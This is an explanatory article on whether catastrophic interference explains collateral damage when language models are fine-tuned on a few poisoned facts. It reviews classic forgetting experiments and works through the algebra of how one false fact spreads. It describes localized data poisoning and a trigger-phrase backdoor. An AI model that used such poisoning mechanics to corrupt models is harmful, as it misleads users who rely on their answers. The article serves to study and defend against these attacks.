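# Does catastrophic interference explain the collateral damage from poisoning a few facts in a language model?

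## What is catastrophic interference, and what does it mean to poison a few facts?

Catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, is the sudden and severe loss of earlier learning in a neural network when it is trained on new material without the old. Researchers established it around 1989 in networks that were tiny by today's standards. In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained large language models on a few false statements and found that the models then also got facts wrong that nobody had altered. This resembles catastrophic interference, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the cause is the same. The older theory makes fairly definite predictions about which facts should suffer and what would restore them, so measurements on language models can help test whether it explains the collateral damage from poisoning a few facts.

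### How a language model learns

A neural network consists of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight, and a large language model has billions of weights. Text enters the network as numbers, and each layer turns the pattern of activity it receives into a new one. The pattern that stands for a particular input, such as a company's name, is that input's representation. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, the network develops these patterns during training; engineers don't write them by hand. The representations of two inputs can overlap a lot or very little, and this overlap is central to the theory of interference.

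Training works by gradient descent. An algorithm runs a batch of text through the network, scores the errors as a single number, the loss *L*, and computes for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that number. Then it moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − η ∇*L*(*w*)

Here *w* is the weights, ∇*L* is the list of slopes and η is the step size. The loss measures only the errors on the current batch. What the model learned earlier is stored in the same weights, and the formula has no term to preserve it.

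Developers first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and teaches it a broad range of facts. Fine-tuning then continues this training on a far smaller and narrower set of texts. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources. It freezes an original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA adjusts about 131,000 if *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows.

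### Sudden loss and gradual loss

People who memorise a second list of word pairs gradually forget the first. In 1989, researchers were startled when a neural network that had learned one set of sums forgot nearly all of them within a few rounds of training on another set. Such networks could retain both old and new items if training mixed the two, which suggests that the order of training caused the forgetting, not a lack of capacity. Training on the new items changed weights that the old ones depended on, and the old items were not repeated to correct those changes.

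Researchers who study language models use the word "catastrophic" more loosely. Among the earlier studies listed in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), one found a loss of about 2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and another found a loss of about 10%. Some losses are much closer to collapse. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 1.3 billion weights a sequence of 1,000 trivia facts, all of them true, and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions. Its score there fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% after LoRA. How much a language model forgets depends heavily on how narrow the new material is and how aggressively the model is trained on it.

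A low score also doesn't show whether the model has lost the underlying knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points to cases in which a different prompt restored a lost ability, and to others in which brief training on a few old examples did. At least some of the knowledge had survived in those cases. "Catastrophic interference" therefore means a loss of performance caused by later training, whether or not the knowledge behind it is gone.

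### One false fact in a true text

Localized poisoning means training a model on text in which one fact or a few facts have been made false and the rest is left true. *Swallowing the Poison Pills* (Peng, Wu and Chen, 2025) gives the example of a short passage saying that Jensen Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded the chip maker Nvidia in 1993 and set up its headquarters in Santa Clara. The poisoned version changes only the year, from 1993 to 1990. Formally, the paper treats a document as a set of factual elements {*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ} and replaces exactly one of them, *Z*ᵢ, with something false.

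The founding year is the target fact here. Its neighbouring facts are those linked to it by a common topic, a shared entity or a chain of shared entities. The location of Nvidia's headquarters is a close neighbour, and the founding year of AMD, a rival maker of graphics chips, is a more distant one.

The definition does not require an attacker. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) takes one of its cases from Facebook posts of January 2020, which claimed that police had arrested 183 arsonists during the Australian bushfires. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. A model trained on web text can learn such a claim even if nobody meant to target the model.

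In a backdoor attack, the better-known kind of poisoning, the poisoned data are meant to make the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The AI company Anthropic, with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models that produced gibberish after one chosen phrase and wrote normally without it. Localized poisoning has no trigger and changes an ordinary answer for anyone who asks, so it is natural to worry that it will damage other ordinary answers too.

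NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's objective. Under this classification, localized poisoning is a form of targeted poisoning, which changes a model's output on a small number of chosen cases. Availability poisoning instead degrades a model on all inputs, so standard performance scores usually catch it. Because the classification is based on the attacker's objective, experiments are needed to determine whether a targeted change affects only the chosen cases.

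### Three senses of "local"

The word "localized" has several meanings. Peng and colleagues alone use it, or "locality", to describe three things: the data, where a single factual element changes; the weights, whose total change they expect to be small; and the damage, because the model loses the target fact but keeps its benchmark scores. A training run can have any of these properties without the others.

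Locality in the data holds by construction. One year differs and the other statements stand.

A change is local in the weights if it alters only a few parameters, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released models before and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example texts, and found that only 6% to 15% of the weights had stayed the same. Those models had gone through general-purpose training, and a brief run on one false date might well leave more weights unchanged, but there is no reason to expect the changes to be confined to a small part of the network.

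LoRA trains few numbers but changes nearly every weight in the matrix *W*, because the product *BA* has as many entries as *W* and in general almost none of them are zero. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) group LoRA with full fine-tuning because both modify representations that many tasks share. This matters for the evidence because Peng and colleagues poisoned their models through LoRA. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used LoRA in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, where they replaced single facts with plausible false ones to see what happened to other facts.

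Locality in effect means that few answers change. The definition is strict in knowledge editing, the field that tries to correct single facts in a trained model. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), an edit is local if the answers to unrelated questions stay the same. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for poisoning attacks, uses a much looser test. It counts an attack that injects content as localized if the model remains as helpful and harmless as it was before, so a model could pass with dozens of wrong founding years in it.

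The evidence is mixed on whether changing few weights changes few answers. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT rewrite weights only in selected layers, yet *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that current editing methods distort both related and unrelated facts. Lin and colleagues did better with a memory layer of a million slots, only a small number of which are used for each word. When they updated 500 slots at a time, the NaturalQuestions score fell by 11%, compared with 89% and 71% for the usual methods. The small number of slots only partly explains this result. When they chose the same number of slots by how often the new text used them, without considering how rarely other text did, the model learned about as well but forgot more. The damage therefore depends on which weights change as well as how many, and it is greater when other knowledge also uses those weights.

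Poisoning by fine-tuning limits the training data to a few chosen facts, but it doesn't limit which weights change or what else the model gets wrong. Gradient descent changes the weights in whatever direction most steeply lowers the loss on the false sentence. Researchers have to measure whether the changes are confined to a few weights and whether they affect only the chosen facts.

### Damage to the target, to other facts and to everything

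Suppose a model is fine-tuned on the altered Nvidia passage and now gives 1990 as the founding year. That is damage to the target. If the model also gets AMD's founding year wrong, that is collateral damage, meaning an error on an untargeted fact that the model got right before the training. Peng and colleagues found that errors about AMD became more frequent after they poisoned facts about Nvidia. If the model gets worse at algebra, anatomy and the other subjects, and the errors aren't concentrated on topics close to Nvidia, that is general degradation.

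In practice the last two blur into each other, since a model that is worse at everything will also get some untargeted facts wrong. Good measurements keep them apart. *SCAN* (2026), a paper on knowledge editing, scores locality on facts outside the scope of the edit and general ability on tests such as MMLU. Zhang and colleagues go further and measure damage by distance. They arrange facts in a graph, with a link between any two that share an entity, and sample facts from one to five links away from the altered one. They keep only those that the model answered correctly beforehand and compute the flip rate at each distance *d*:

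FR(*d*) = *F*(*d*) / *C*(*d*)

*C*(*d*) is the number of facts at distance *d* that the model originally got right, and *F*(*d*) is the number of those it now gets wrong. A model that got 20 of the sampled facts right and now gets 5 of those wrong has a flip rate of 25%. Zhang and colleagues also asked each model 50 unrelated factual questions to rule out a general collapse. Each question counts for two percentage points, so this check could miss a mild general loss.

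General performance can fall only slightly even when poisoning badly damages its target. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the largest amount of poisoned text that Peng and colleagues used lowered the MMLU score from 68.3 to 67.1. Training can also cause a broad loss whether or not the text is false. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of one model on texts that matched except that some named false capital cities and others named the true ones. The copy trained on false capitals scored 4.39 points below the original model on MMLU, but only 0.31 points below the copy trained on true ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. Almost all of the broad loss therefore came from the training itself rather than the false capitals. The comparison doesn't show whether neighbouring facts were damaged, because MMLU is so broad that it barely tests them.

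### What depends on the answer

Someone who suspects that a model has learned a false founding year can quickly check that year, but there are far too many other facts to test one by one. If interference causes the damage, the facts to check first are those whose representations overlap with the target's, which may not be the ones a person would call related. The model may instead have drawn a wrong general lesson from the false text, for instance that chip companies are a few years older than they really are. In that case, the errors should be in the same direction, and the facts to check are those the lesson applies to.

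The right repair also depends on the cause. If interference explains the damage, mixing old facts into the training should prevent much of it, and a short refresher should restore an old fact if some trace of it remains. Zhang and colleagues reduced the losses in their experiments by constraining the model to keep its original behaviour on a small set of facts of the kind that flipped most often. If the model has instead learned a wrong general lesson, a refresher on scattered facts may do little, because the model can keep the lesson after any one of its consequences is corrected. Correcting only the poisoned facts may not be enough either. When Tian and Rizoiu retrained their models on the true capitals, the models gave the right answers again, but their choices in a guessing game that relied on those capitals did not recover.

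## What did the original experiments show?

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the experiment with sums in 1989 and gave catastrophic interference its name. They wanted to know whether neural networks could serve as models of human memory. Many researchers who took up the problem in the next few years shared that interest, so the early experiments use material from classrooms and memory laboratories and often compare networks with people.

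### The ones and the twos

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, describe the network that McCloskey and Cohen used. It had 28 input units, a hidden layer of 50 units and 24 output units. Twelve input units coded each of the two numbers in a problem, and four coded the operation. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units out of its twelve, so the codes for 1 and 2 shared two active units, which made 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 very similar inputs. An answer counted as correct if the output pattern was closer to the right sum than to any other possible answer.

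McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on 17 "ones" facts, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on 17 "twos" facts and kept testing it on the ones without training it on them further. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, 30% after two, 20% after five, 1% after ten and zero by the fifteenth. Accuracy also fell sharply on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 when training on the twos began, even though these sums were in both sets. Yet the same network learned all the sums easily when the training drew them at random from the whole set.

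Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment with 16 problems in each set and no sums in common. Averaged over five runs, the network still got 8.6 of the 16 ones problems right after one pass through the twos problems, and 2.8 after five passes. They got much the same results with 13 or 25 hidden units as with 50, which is further evidence that the network wasn't simply running out of capacity.

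The twos don't contradict the ones. For example, 2 + 5 = 7 is consistent with 1 + 5 = 6. Training on true answers made the network lose other true answers, so this kind of damage doesn't require a falsehood. However, the experiment can't show how far the damage spreads or distinguish collateral damage from general degradation. The network had learned only the ones before it trained on the twos, so the experiment couldn't test less closely related facts.

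### One cue and two answers

McCloskey and Cohen's other main experiment is closer to poisoning, which usually replaces the answer to a question that the model can already answer. They took the design from a 1959 study of people's memory for word pairs by the psychologists Barnes and Underwood. *APECS* (McLaren, 1993) summarises the procedure. People learned eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", until they made no mistakes. They then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, so that "dax" now went with "keen", until they got more than 90% right. Psychologists call this the AB–AC design, because the cue A goes first with the response B and then with C. When asked for the original adjectives, people still recalled about half of them. Control groups suggested that the passage of time alone did not explain the loss.

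The network received the cue together with a pattern representing the list, so the input indicated which response was wanted. It could reach 100% on both lists when training alternated between them. When it was trained on one list and then the other, it lost nearly everything from the first. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, compare its results with the human ones and point out that the old list had virtually disappeared before the network got any of the new list right, so for a while it could produce neither answer. Later, its errors were responses from the new list. In McLaren's example, the cue "dax" with the pattern for the first list now produces "keen".

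McCloskey and Cohen tried to reduce the interference by changing the number of hidden units and the size of the training steps, training the network on the first list well past mastery, and freezing some of the connections. None of these changes reduced it to the level seen in people.

In poisoning terms, the AB–AC design measures damage to the target, because it tests the same cues that were given new answers. An attacker would want the old answers to be lost. The design has no real equivalent of a neighbouring fact, because the pairs are arbitrary and nothing about "dax" bears on the other seven syllables.

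Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested whether the problem extended to recognition, the ability to tell studied items from new ones. His networks studied items in sequence and rapidly forgot even well-learned ones. A single trial on new material caused a significant loss. Items learned as a group were retained better than items learned singly, but they still suffered large losses. Recognition also did not improve steadily as the networks learned, and it sometimes declined, whereas people generally get better at it with study.

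The order of training can do even more harm than that. Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, taught networks to reproduce ten random patterns, one at a time, practising each until the output was almost perfect and then never returning to it. By the end, the networks reproduced the ten patterns less accurately than before any training. Learning the patterns in two blocks of five did less harm but still caused considerable interference. Accompanying each new pattern with three or four earlier ones, drawn at random from everything learned so far, worked well. Practising only the most recent patterns helped much less, although it took about as many repetitions, so the effect of a refresher depends on which old items it includes as well as how many.

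### How much was really lost?

A network that answers none of its old questions correctly may still retain some of what it learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg tested for this with a method that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus had applied to human memory in 1885. If a learner has completely forgotten a list, relearning it should take as long as learning a comparable new list. If relearning is faster, the difference is called savings, and it implies that some memory of the old list survived.

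They trained a network on the ones and then on the twos, which left it with 12.5% of the ones correct. Then they retrained it on the ones mixed with a new set, the threes. It got 86.3% of the ones right after three passes and 97.5% after five. Part of this recovery was simply fast learning, since the network did about equally well on the threes during those five passes. The evidence for savings is that it did clearly better on the ones than on the threes, but only over the first 25 passes as a whole. A separate run, in which a fresh network learned both sets together from the start, found no difference in difficulty between them, so the advantage came from earlier learning that had survived.

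Another demonstration in the same paper is closer to the case of one altered fact. Hetherington and Seidenberg took a network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable English words, including "tint", and trained it on a single word, "pint", an exception that is spelled almost the same but has a different vowel sound. Over 20 trials on "pint", the error on "tint" rose steadily. Two trials on "tint" then brought its error below its starting level.

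Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded that McCloskey and Cohen had made the problem look worse than it was by training in strict blocks. Children who move on to the twos still see some ones on their worksheets. A network trained in a similar way, with new sums phased in as old ones were phased out, still got 91% of the ones right after 2,730 trials on problems that included no ones. The objection is fair for how children learn arithmetic, but it applies less to language models, because fine-tuning is close to strict blocking unless the developers deliberately mix old material back in.

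Savings also varied between networks. Later work found that the loss was not always so easy to reverse, and researchers began to report both how many old answers a network got wrong and how quickly it relearned them. Studies of poisoned models need both measures too.

### The penguin that could not fly

Unlike arbitrary word pairs, most real knowledge is interrelated. Much of what a person knows about robins comes from knowledge of other birds, and some from knowledge of animals in general. McClelland and colleagues studied what happens when new facts enter knowledge structured this way. Their simulation of learning about a penguin is the closest classic counterpart to poisoning one fact.

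The original experiments used a network that David Rumelhart designed in 1990 to learn about eight plants and animals (oak, pine, rose, daisy, robin, canary, salmon and sunfish) and the categories they belong to, such as tree, bird and animal. Each input combines a concept with one of four relations, "isa", "has", "can" and "is", and the network has to activate every correct completion. For "robin can", the correct outputs are "grow", "move" and "fly". Each concept has its own input unit, so nothing in the input makes a robin more like a canary than like an oak. That unit feeds into eight others, whose pattern of activity is the network's representation of the concept.

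McClelland and colleagues trained the network for 500 passes through all the true statements, in small steps and with the statements mixed. After 25 passes the representations were in no sensible order. The oak's, for example, was closer to the canary's than to the pine's. By 200 passes the plants had separated from the animals. By 500 the two birds were more similar to each other than to anything else, and the same was true of the two fish, the two trees and the two flowers. These similarities developed because the network had to produce similar answers for similar things.

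They are also useful. Suppose the network is trained only on what kind of thing a sparrow is, while training on everything else continues. It comes to represent the sparrow much as it represents the robin and the canary. It can then answer questions about what a sparrow has and can do wherever those two birds agree, without training on those questions. Where they differ, its answer is a compromise between them.

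Then came the penguin. The new facts were that a penguin is a bird, that it can swim and that it cannot fly, which is inconsistent with what the network had learned about birds. In focused training, the network saw only the new facts, over and over. In interleaved training, the same facts joined the full set of statements about plants and animals. The training steps were the same size in both conditions. As training went on, McClelland and colleagues tested the network on the "can" relation for all 15 original concepts, categories included. For each question they added up the errors over the output units:

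*E* = Σᵢ |*t*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ|

Here *t*ᵢ is the correct activation of output unit *i* and *a*ᵢ is its actual activation. The target was 0.95 for a unit that should be on and 0.05 for one that should be off. If the network answered for a robin exactly as it should for a penguin, it would be wrong by 0.9 on "swim" and by 0.9 on "fly", a total error of 1.8. The same mistake about a salmon would produce no error at all, because a salmon and a penguin can do the same things:

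| | grow | move | swim | fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Robin | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Salmon | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Oak | yes | no | no | no |

With focused training, the network learned about the penguin quickly, but its other knowledge got worse. It came to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent all plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about other birds worsened most, especially those that distinguish these birds from penguins. Its answers about fish improved slightly. McClelland and colleagues describe the interference as "not quite as catastrophic" as in McCloskey and Cohen's experiment, but it was far greater than with interleaved training.

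The table helps explain part of this pattern. Damage occurs where the old and new answers disagree, which is why the network's answers about robins got worse and its answers about salmon did not. Disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because an oak differs from a penguin on two of these four answers, just as a robin does, yet the network attributed the penguin's characteristics to plants less than to animals. The similarity of the network's representations seems to matter too.

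Interleaved training was much slower, because the penguin facts were mixed in with everything else and the network also learned less from each presentation of them. But the network eventually gave the right answers about penguins, and interference with its other knowledge was never more than slight. Practice on the other statements kept correcting any change that made robins flightless, which gave the network time to adjust its representations to accommodate a bird that was an exception.

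If localized poisoning works the same way, then a model trained repeatedly on one altered fact should give wrong answers about similar things, and those answers should shift towards the altered one. A false founding year for Nvidia should harm the model's answers about when other chip makers were founded more than its answers about rivers. The model should still answer some untargeted questions correctly because the new answer is also right for them. A flip rate would not measure an improvement like the one for the fish.

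The simulation also makes it harder to separate two explanations of collateral damage. When the network began to treat robins as flightless, it was both losing an old memory and extending a new fact to similar cases. The shared representations that let it infer what a sparrow can do also caused it to apply the penguin's limitations to the robin. Errors that resemble the false fact are therefore compatible with interference, and don't by themselves show that a model has learned a general lesson.

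This one simulation supports only limited conclusions. McClelland and colleagues tested the network only on what the old concepts can do. They did not report whether it still answered correctly that a robin has feathers or that a rose is a flower, so the damage may have stayed within the relation they trained or spread beyond it. They also measured the size of the error, not the number of answers that changed from right to wrong. The penguin was a new concept, so its facts didn't overwrite anything the network had learned about penguins, whereas poisoning overwrites an old answer, as the second list of word pairs did. None of the classic experiments combines a replaced answer with a structured set of neighbouring facts.

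### Small networks and true facts

Except for the one that pronounced words, these networks learned only a page or two of material. A language model has learned from vastly more text before anyone poisons it, and that could change the outcome. There were signs by the 1990s that earlier training matters. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a workshop summary, includes a technique that trains a network on a large body of similar items before the new ones arrive. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) found in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* that large pretrained networks resist forgetting significantly better than networks that start from random weights. Collapses like that of the ones addition facts are therefore a poor guide to how much a language model will lose. The pattern of the damage may carry over better than the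 amount, but experiments on small networks can't establish that.

The early experiments also didn't test the effect of false facts. The sums were true, the word pairs were neither true nor false, and it is true that penguins can't fly. Nobody trained a matching network on a false version of the same facts, for example that robins swim, to see whether it would do more harm. Like a false statement, the penguin facts conflicted with what the network had already learned, and the conflict was severe because every bird in its earlier training could fly. A wrong founding year may conflict much less, since a company could as plausibly have been founded in 1990 as in 1993. If the damage comes from conflict with existing knowledge, training on a surprising true fact could do more harm than training on a plausible false one.

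## Why does changing one association change others?

When the network in the penguin simulation learned its new facts, the weight updates also changed its answers about robins, which those facts didn't mention. For a very simple memory, a few lines of algebra give the size and direction of the change that learning one association causes in every other answer. A similar rule holds approximately for deep networks.

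### A memory made of one matrix

Suppose that a memory consists of a single matrix of weights, *W*. A list of numbers *k*, the key, stands for a question, and another list *v*, the value, stands for its answer. The memory answers by multiplication, so its output is *Wk*. If the loss is half the squared distance between *v* and *Wk*, one step of gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

*W* ← *W* + η(*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ

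The error, *v* − *Wk*, is the taught answer minus the current one, and *k*ᵀ is the key written as a row. Multiplying the error column by this row gives a matrix, called the outer product, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the error on output *i* times the activity of input *j*. Weights from active inputs therefore change in proportion to that activity, and weights from inactive inputs stay the same.

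Another question, with the key *k*′, uses the same matrix. Its output was *Wk*′ before the step. Afterwards it is:

*Wk*′ + η(*k*·*k*′)(*v* − *Wk*)

The dot product *k*·*k*′ multiplies the matching entries of the two keys and adds the results. If both keys have length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical keys and 0 for perpendicular ones. The other answer moves by the step size times this dot product times the error.

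Peng and colleagues treat some layers of a language model as memories of this kind and use the same update to explain why consistent false examples change the target so effectively. They work out the effect on the target's own key but not on its neighbours.

### From 1993 to 1990

In this example, the output (1, 0) represents 1993 and (0, 1) represents 1990, and the larger number determines the memory's answer. The target fact, Nvidia's founding year, has the key *k* = (1, 0). An invented second company, also founded in 1993, has the key *k*′ = (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their overlap, *c*, is 0.6. A matrix with the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0) gives the output (1, 0) for both companies, so both answers are initially correct.

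We now train the memory on the false year alone until its output for Nvidia is exactly (0, 1). Each step adds a multiple of *k*ᵀ to each row of the matrix, so the total change to the matrix is the change in Nvidia's output, (−1, 1), times *k*ᵀ. The rows are now (0, 0.5) and (1, 0). The output for the second company is (0.4, 0.6), so the memory gives 1990 for that company even though it was not in the training data.

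In general, a neighbour that shares the target's old answer ends at (1 − *c*, *c*), and it flips once *c* exceeds 0.5. Neighbours with other answers fare differently. With a third output number to represent 1999, the results for a positive overlap are:

| Neighbour's correct year | Output before | Output after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 (the target's old answer) | (1, 0, 0) | (1 − *c*, *c*, 0) | Flips to 1990 if *c* exceeds 0.5 |
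| 1990 (the taught answer) | (0, 1, 0) | (−*c*, 1 + *c*, 0) | Keeps its answer by a wider margin |
| 1999 (a third answer) | (0, 0, 1) | (−*c*, *c*, 1) | Keeps its answer at any *c* below 1 |

A company founded in 1999 keeps its answer even at an overlap of 0.9, because the training raises the number for 1990 to only 0.9 and leaves the number for 1999 at 1. This protection requires the vectors for the answers to be perpendicular, which may not be true of years in a real model. If the memory chose the year whose vector best matched its output, and the vector for a third year had an overlap of 0.5 with the vector for 1993 and none with the vector for 1990, the answer for a neighbour founded in that third year would change to 1990 once *c* exceeded two thirds.

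Overlap can also be negative, which reverses the pattern. With a *c* of −0.6, a neighbour that correctly had 1990 would end at (0.6, 0.4) and flip to 1993.

The flip rate can hide how gradual these changes are. A neighbour with an overlap of 0.49 changes almost as much as one with an overlap of 0.51, but only the second counts as a loss. Measuring how much support the taught answer gains would show the change in both.

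### Adding up and undoing the changes

Suppose the training falsifies two founding years instead of one. The two target keys are perpendicular, and each has an overlap of 0.3 with the key of a third company founded in 1993. Either change alone would leave that company's output at (0.7, 0.3), which is still the right answer, but both together would leave it at (0.4, 0.6), which is wrong. With four such targets, even a company founded in 1999 would get a wrong answer, because its output would be (−1.2, 1.2, 1).

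The effects don't always add up in full. If the two targets had an overlap of 0.5 with each other, training on one would partly train the other. The combined push on the third company would be 0.4 instead of 0.6, and its answer wouldn't change. Because pushes can combine, poisoning hundreds of facts at once can flip answers that no single fact would flip, so dividing the damage by the number of facts doesn't show what one of them would do alone.

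Interleaving prevents the damage in this memory. As long as the keys of Nvidia and its neighbour differ, some matrix gives 1990 for one and 1993 for the other, and training on both facts finds it. Interleaving also protects facts that are not in the mixture. Suppose Nvidia and two neighbours founded in 1993 all overlap with one another by *c* = 0.6. Training on Nvidia alone moves both neighbours 0.6 of the way to 1990, so both answers flip to 1990. If the training includes the true year of one neighbour, the other moves only *c*/(1 + *c*), or 0.375, of the way and keeps its answer.

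Repair can be quick too. With a step size of 0.2, one training step on the neighbouring company at (0.4, 0.6) brings it to (0.52, 0.48), so its answer is 1993 again. Reversing the target, Nvidia, which is at (0, 1), would take four steps. Part of the neighbour's old answer was never lost, because training on Nvidia didn't change the weight of 0.5 from the second input, which still contributes 0.4 to the neighbour's output for 1993. However, repairing the neighbour hardly affects the poisoned fact, since the same step moves Nvidia's output only to about (0.07, 0.93) and the memory still gives 1990.

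### The same rule in a deep network

In a deep network, a weight affects the output through all the layers that follow it, so one matrix can't describe the whole network. For a single small step, though, calculus gives a rule of the same form. Let *f*(*x*) be one of the network's output scores for the input *x*, such as the score for 1990, and let ∇*f*(*x*) be the list of slopes that shows how this score depends on each weight. If a training step on *x* corrects this score, the same score for another input *x*′ changes by approximately

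Δ*f*(*x*′) ≈ −η [∇*f*(*x*′)·∇*f*(*x*)] ∂*L*/∂*f*(*x*)

The term in brackets, called the neural tangent kernel, is the inner product of two gradients. It is large if the two scores depend strongly on the same weights and in the same direction. For the one-matrix memory, it equals *k*·*k*′. The last factor, the slope of the loss with respect to the score, corresponds to the error.

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use this approach to study how training on one example changes a language model's predictions on others. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives the derivation for a network that outputs probabilities. The change in the log-probabilities for *x*′ after one step on *x* has three factors:

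Δ log *p*(*x*′) ≈ −η *A*(*x*′) *K*(*x*′, *x*) *G*(*x*)

*K* is the neural tangent kernel. *G* is the gap between the model's current probabilities for *x* and the taught answer. *A* adjusts the result so that the probabilities for *x*′ still sum to 1.

The gap between the model's prediction and the training target depends on the probability the model already gave the target. Suppose a model gives 1993 a probability of 0.90 as Nvidia's founding year and 1990 a probability of 0.02. A training step towards 1990, the false answer, pushes up the score for 1990 in proportion to 0.98 and pushes down the score for 1993 in proportion to 0.90. If the model had already given 1990 a probability of 0.30, the upward push would be in proportion to 0.70. A true answer that started with the same probability as 1990 would produce an equally large gap.

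The model's confidence in the neighbouring fact also matters. A given change in the difference between two answers' scores changes the odds between them by the same factor, however confident the model was. Making the odds even takes a shift of about 0.4 if they start at 60 to 40 in favour of the right answer, and about 4.6 if they start at 99 to 1. Facts that the model is less confident about can therefore flip first even if they overlap with the target no more than others do, so a fair test of overlap has to compare facts that the model was about equally confident about beforehand.

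Ren illustrates the rule with a network that classifies handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, the network gave a higher probability to "4" when shown a 9, while its prediction for a 0 hardly changed. The strength of these influences varied a lot during training, but their ranking stayed fairly stable after an unsettled early period, so the effects of many steps could accumulate. The network confused similar digits less as it approached convergence, but it was still training on every digit, unlike a model fine-tuned on a single false fact.

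Many small influences can outweigh a direct one for a time. In another of Ren's experiments, a small network learned to sort points into three classes, and some of the points were mislabelled. The network's prediction for a mislabelled point first moved towards its true class, because many similar points with correct labels pulled it that way. As the network learned those points, their gaps shrank and their pull weakened. The prediction then turned towards the wrong label.

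These formulas are accurate for small steps. Their error grows roughly with the square of the step size, and Ren acknowledges that it can matter over a long run. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* gives some reason to expect the approximation to work for fine-tuning. It shows that fine-tuning behaves like learning with the neural tangent kernel if an added penalty keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such explicit penalty. If many passes over a few false statements move the weights far, the overlap measured beforehand may no longer predict the damage well.

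Similar activity is also only part of what makes two inputs interact in a deep network. Training changes each weight matrix by an outer product of the activity that enters the layer, *h*, and a signal that travels back from the output, δ. For two inputs, the inner product of these gradients is

(*h*·*h*′)(δ·δ′)

Two inputs interact strongly through a layer if they produce similar activity there and their outputs depend on that layer in similar ways. The total interaction is the product of these two similarities, summed over all the layers and, in a language model, over word positions. The cosine between two activity patterns reflects only the first similarity, so it could predict damage poorly even if the theory is right.

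### Generalization and interference are the same effect

The same algebra shows whether training on *x* makes the answer to *x*′ better or worse. To a first approximation, the loss on *x*′ changes by

Δ*L*(*x*′) ≈ −η ∇*L*(*x*′)·∇*L*(*x*)

The loss on *x*′ falls if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, which is generalization, and rises if they point in opposite directions, which is interference. In the worked example, training on 1990 for Nvidia ruined the answer for a company founded in 1993. If that company had really been founded in 1990 and the memory had stored the wrong year, the same weight change would have corrected the mistake.

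Ren and Sutherland suggest that this spread may explain one kind of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with facts from the training answer to another. Those facts could be true in their original answer.

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that catastrophic forgetting is a "direct consequence" of overlapping representations. French compared two extremes. A look-up table stores each item separately, so new items can't disturb old ones, but the table can't generalize. A network that spreads every item over all its units can generalize, but new learning easily disrupts earlier learning.

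To test this, French trained a network with eight hidden units on eleven associations and then on one new one. The network then did very badly on one of the old associations. French measured how long the network took to relearn that association and compared this with the overlap between the hidden patterns. To calculate the overlap of two patterns, French took the smaller of the two activations at each unit and averaged the results. For example, the overlap of (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) is 0.3.

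French reduced the overlap by slightly raising the activity of the most active hidden units during training and lowering that of the rest. The standard network needed an average of 330 cycles to relearn the old association. This sharpening cut the average to 81 cycles when applied to one unit and 53 when applied to two. With three units, relearning took 175 cycles, and with four there was no benefit. Relearning time generally rose and fell with the measured overlap.

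This is better evidence than a correlation would be, because French changed the overlap deliberately. But the sharpened networks may have learned everything faster, in which case shorter relearning times wouldn't prove that more of the old association had survived. According to *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, the method was also ineffective for large data sets, because there were too few distinct sharpened patterns for all the items.

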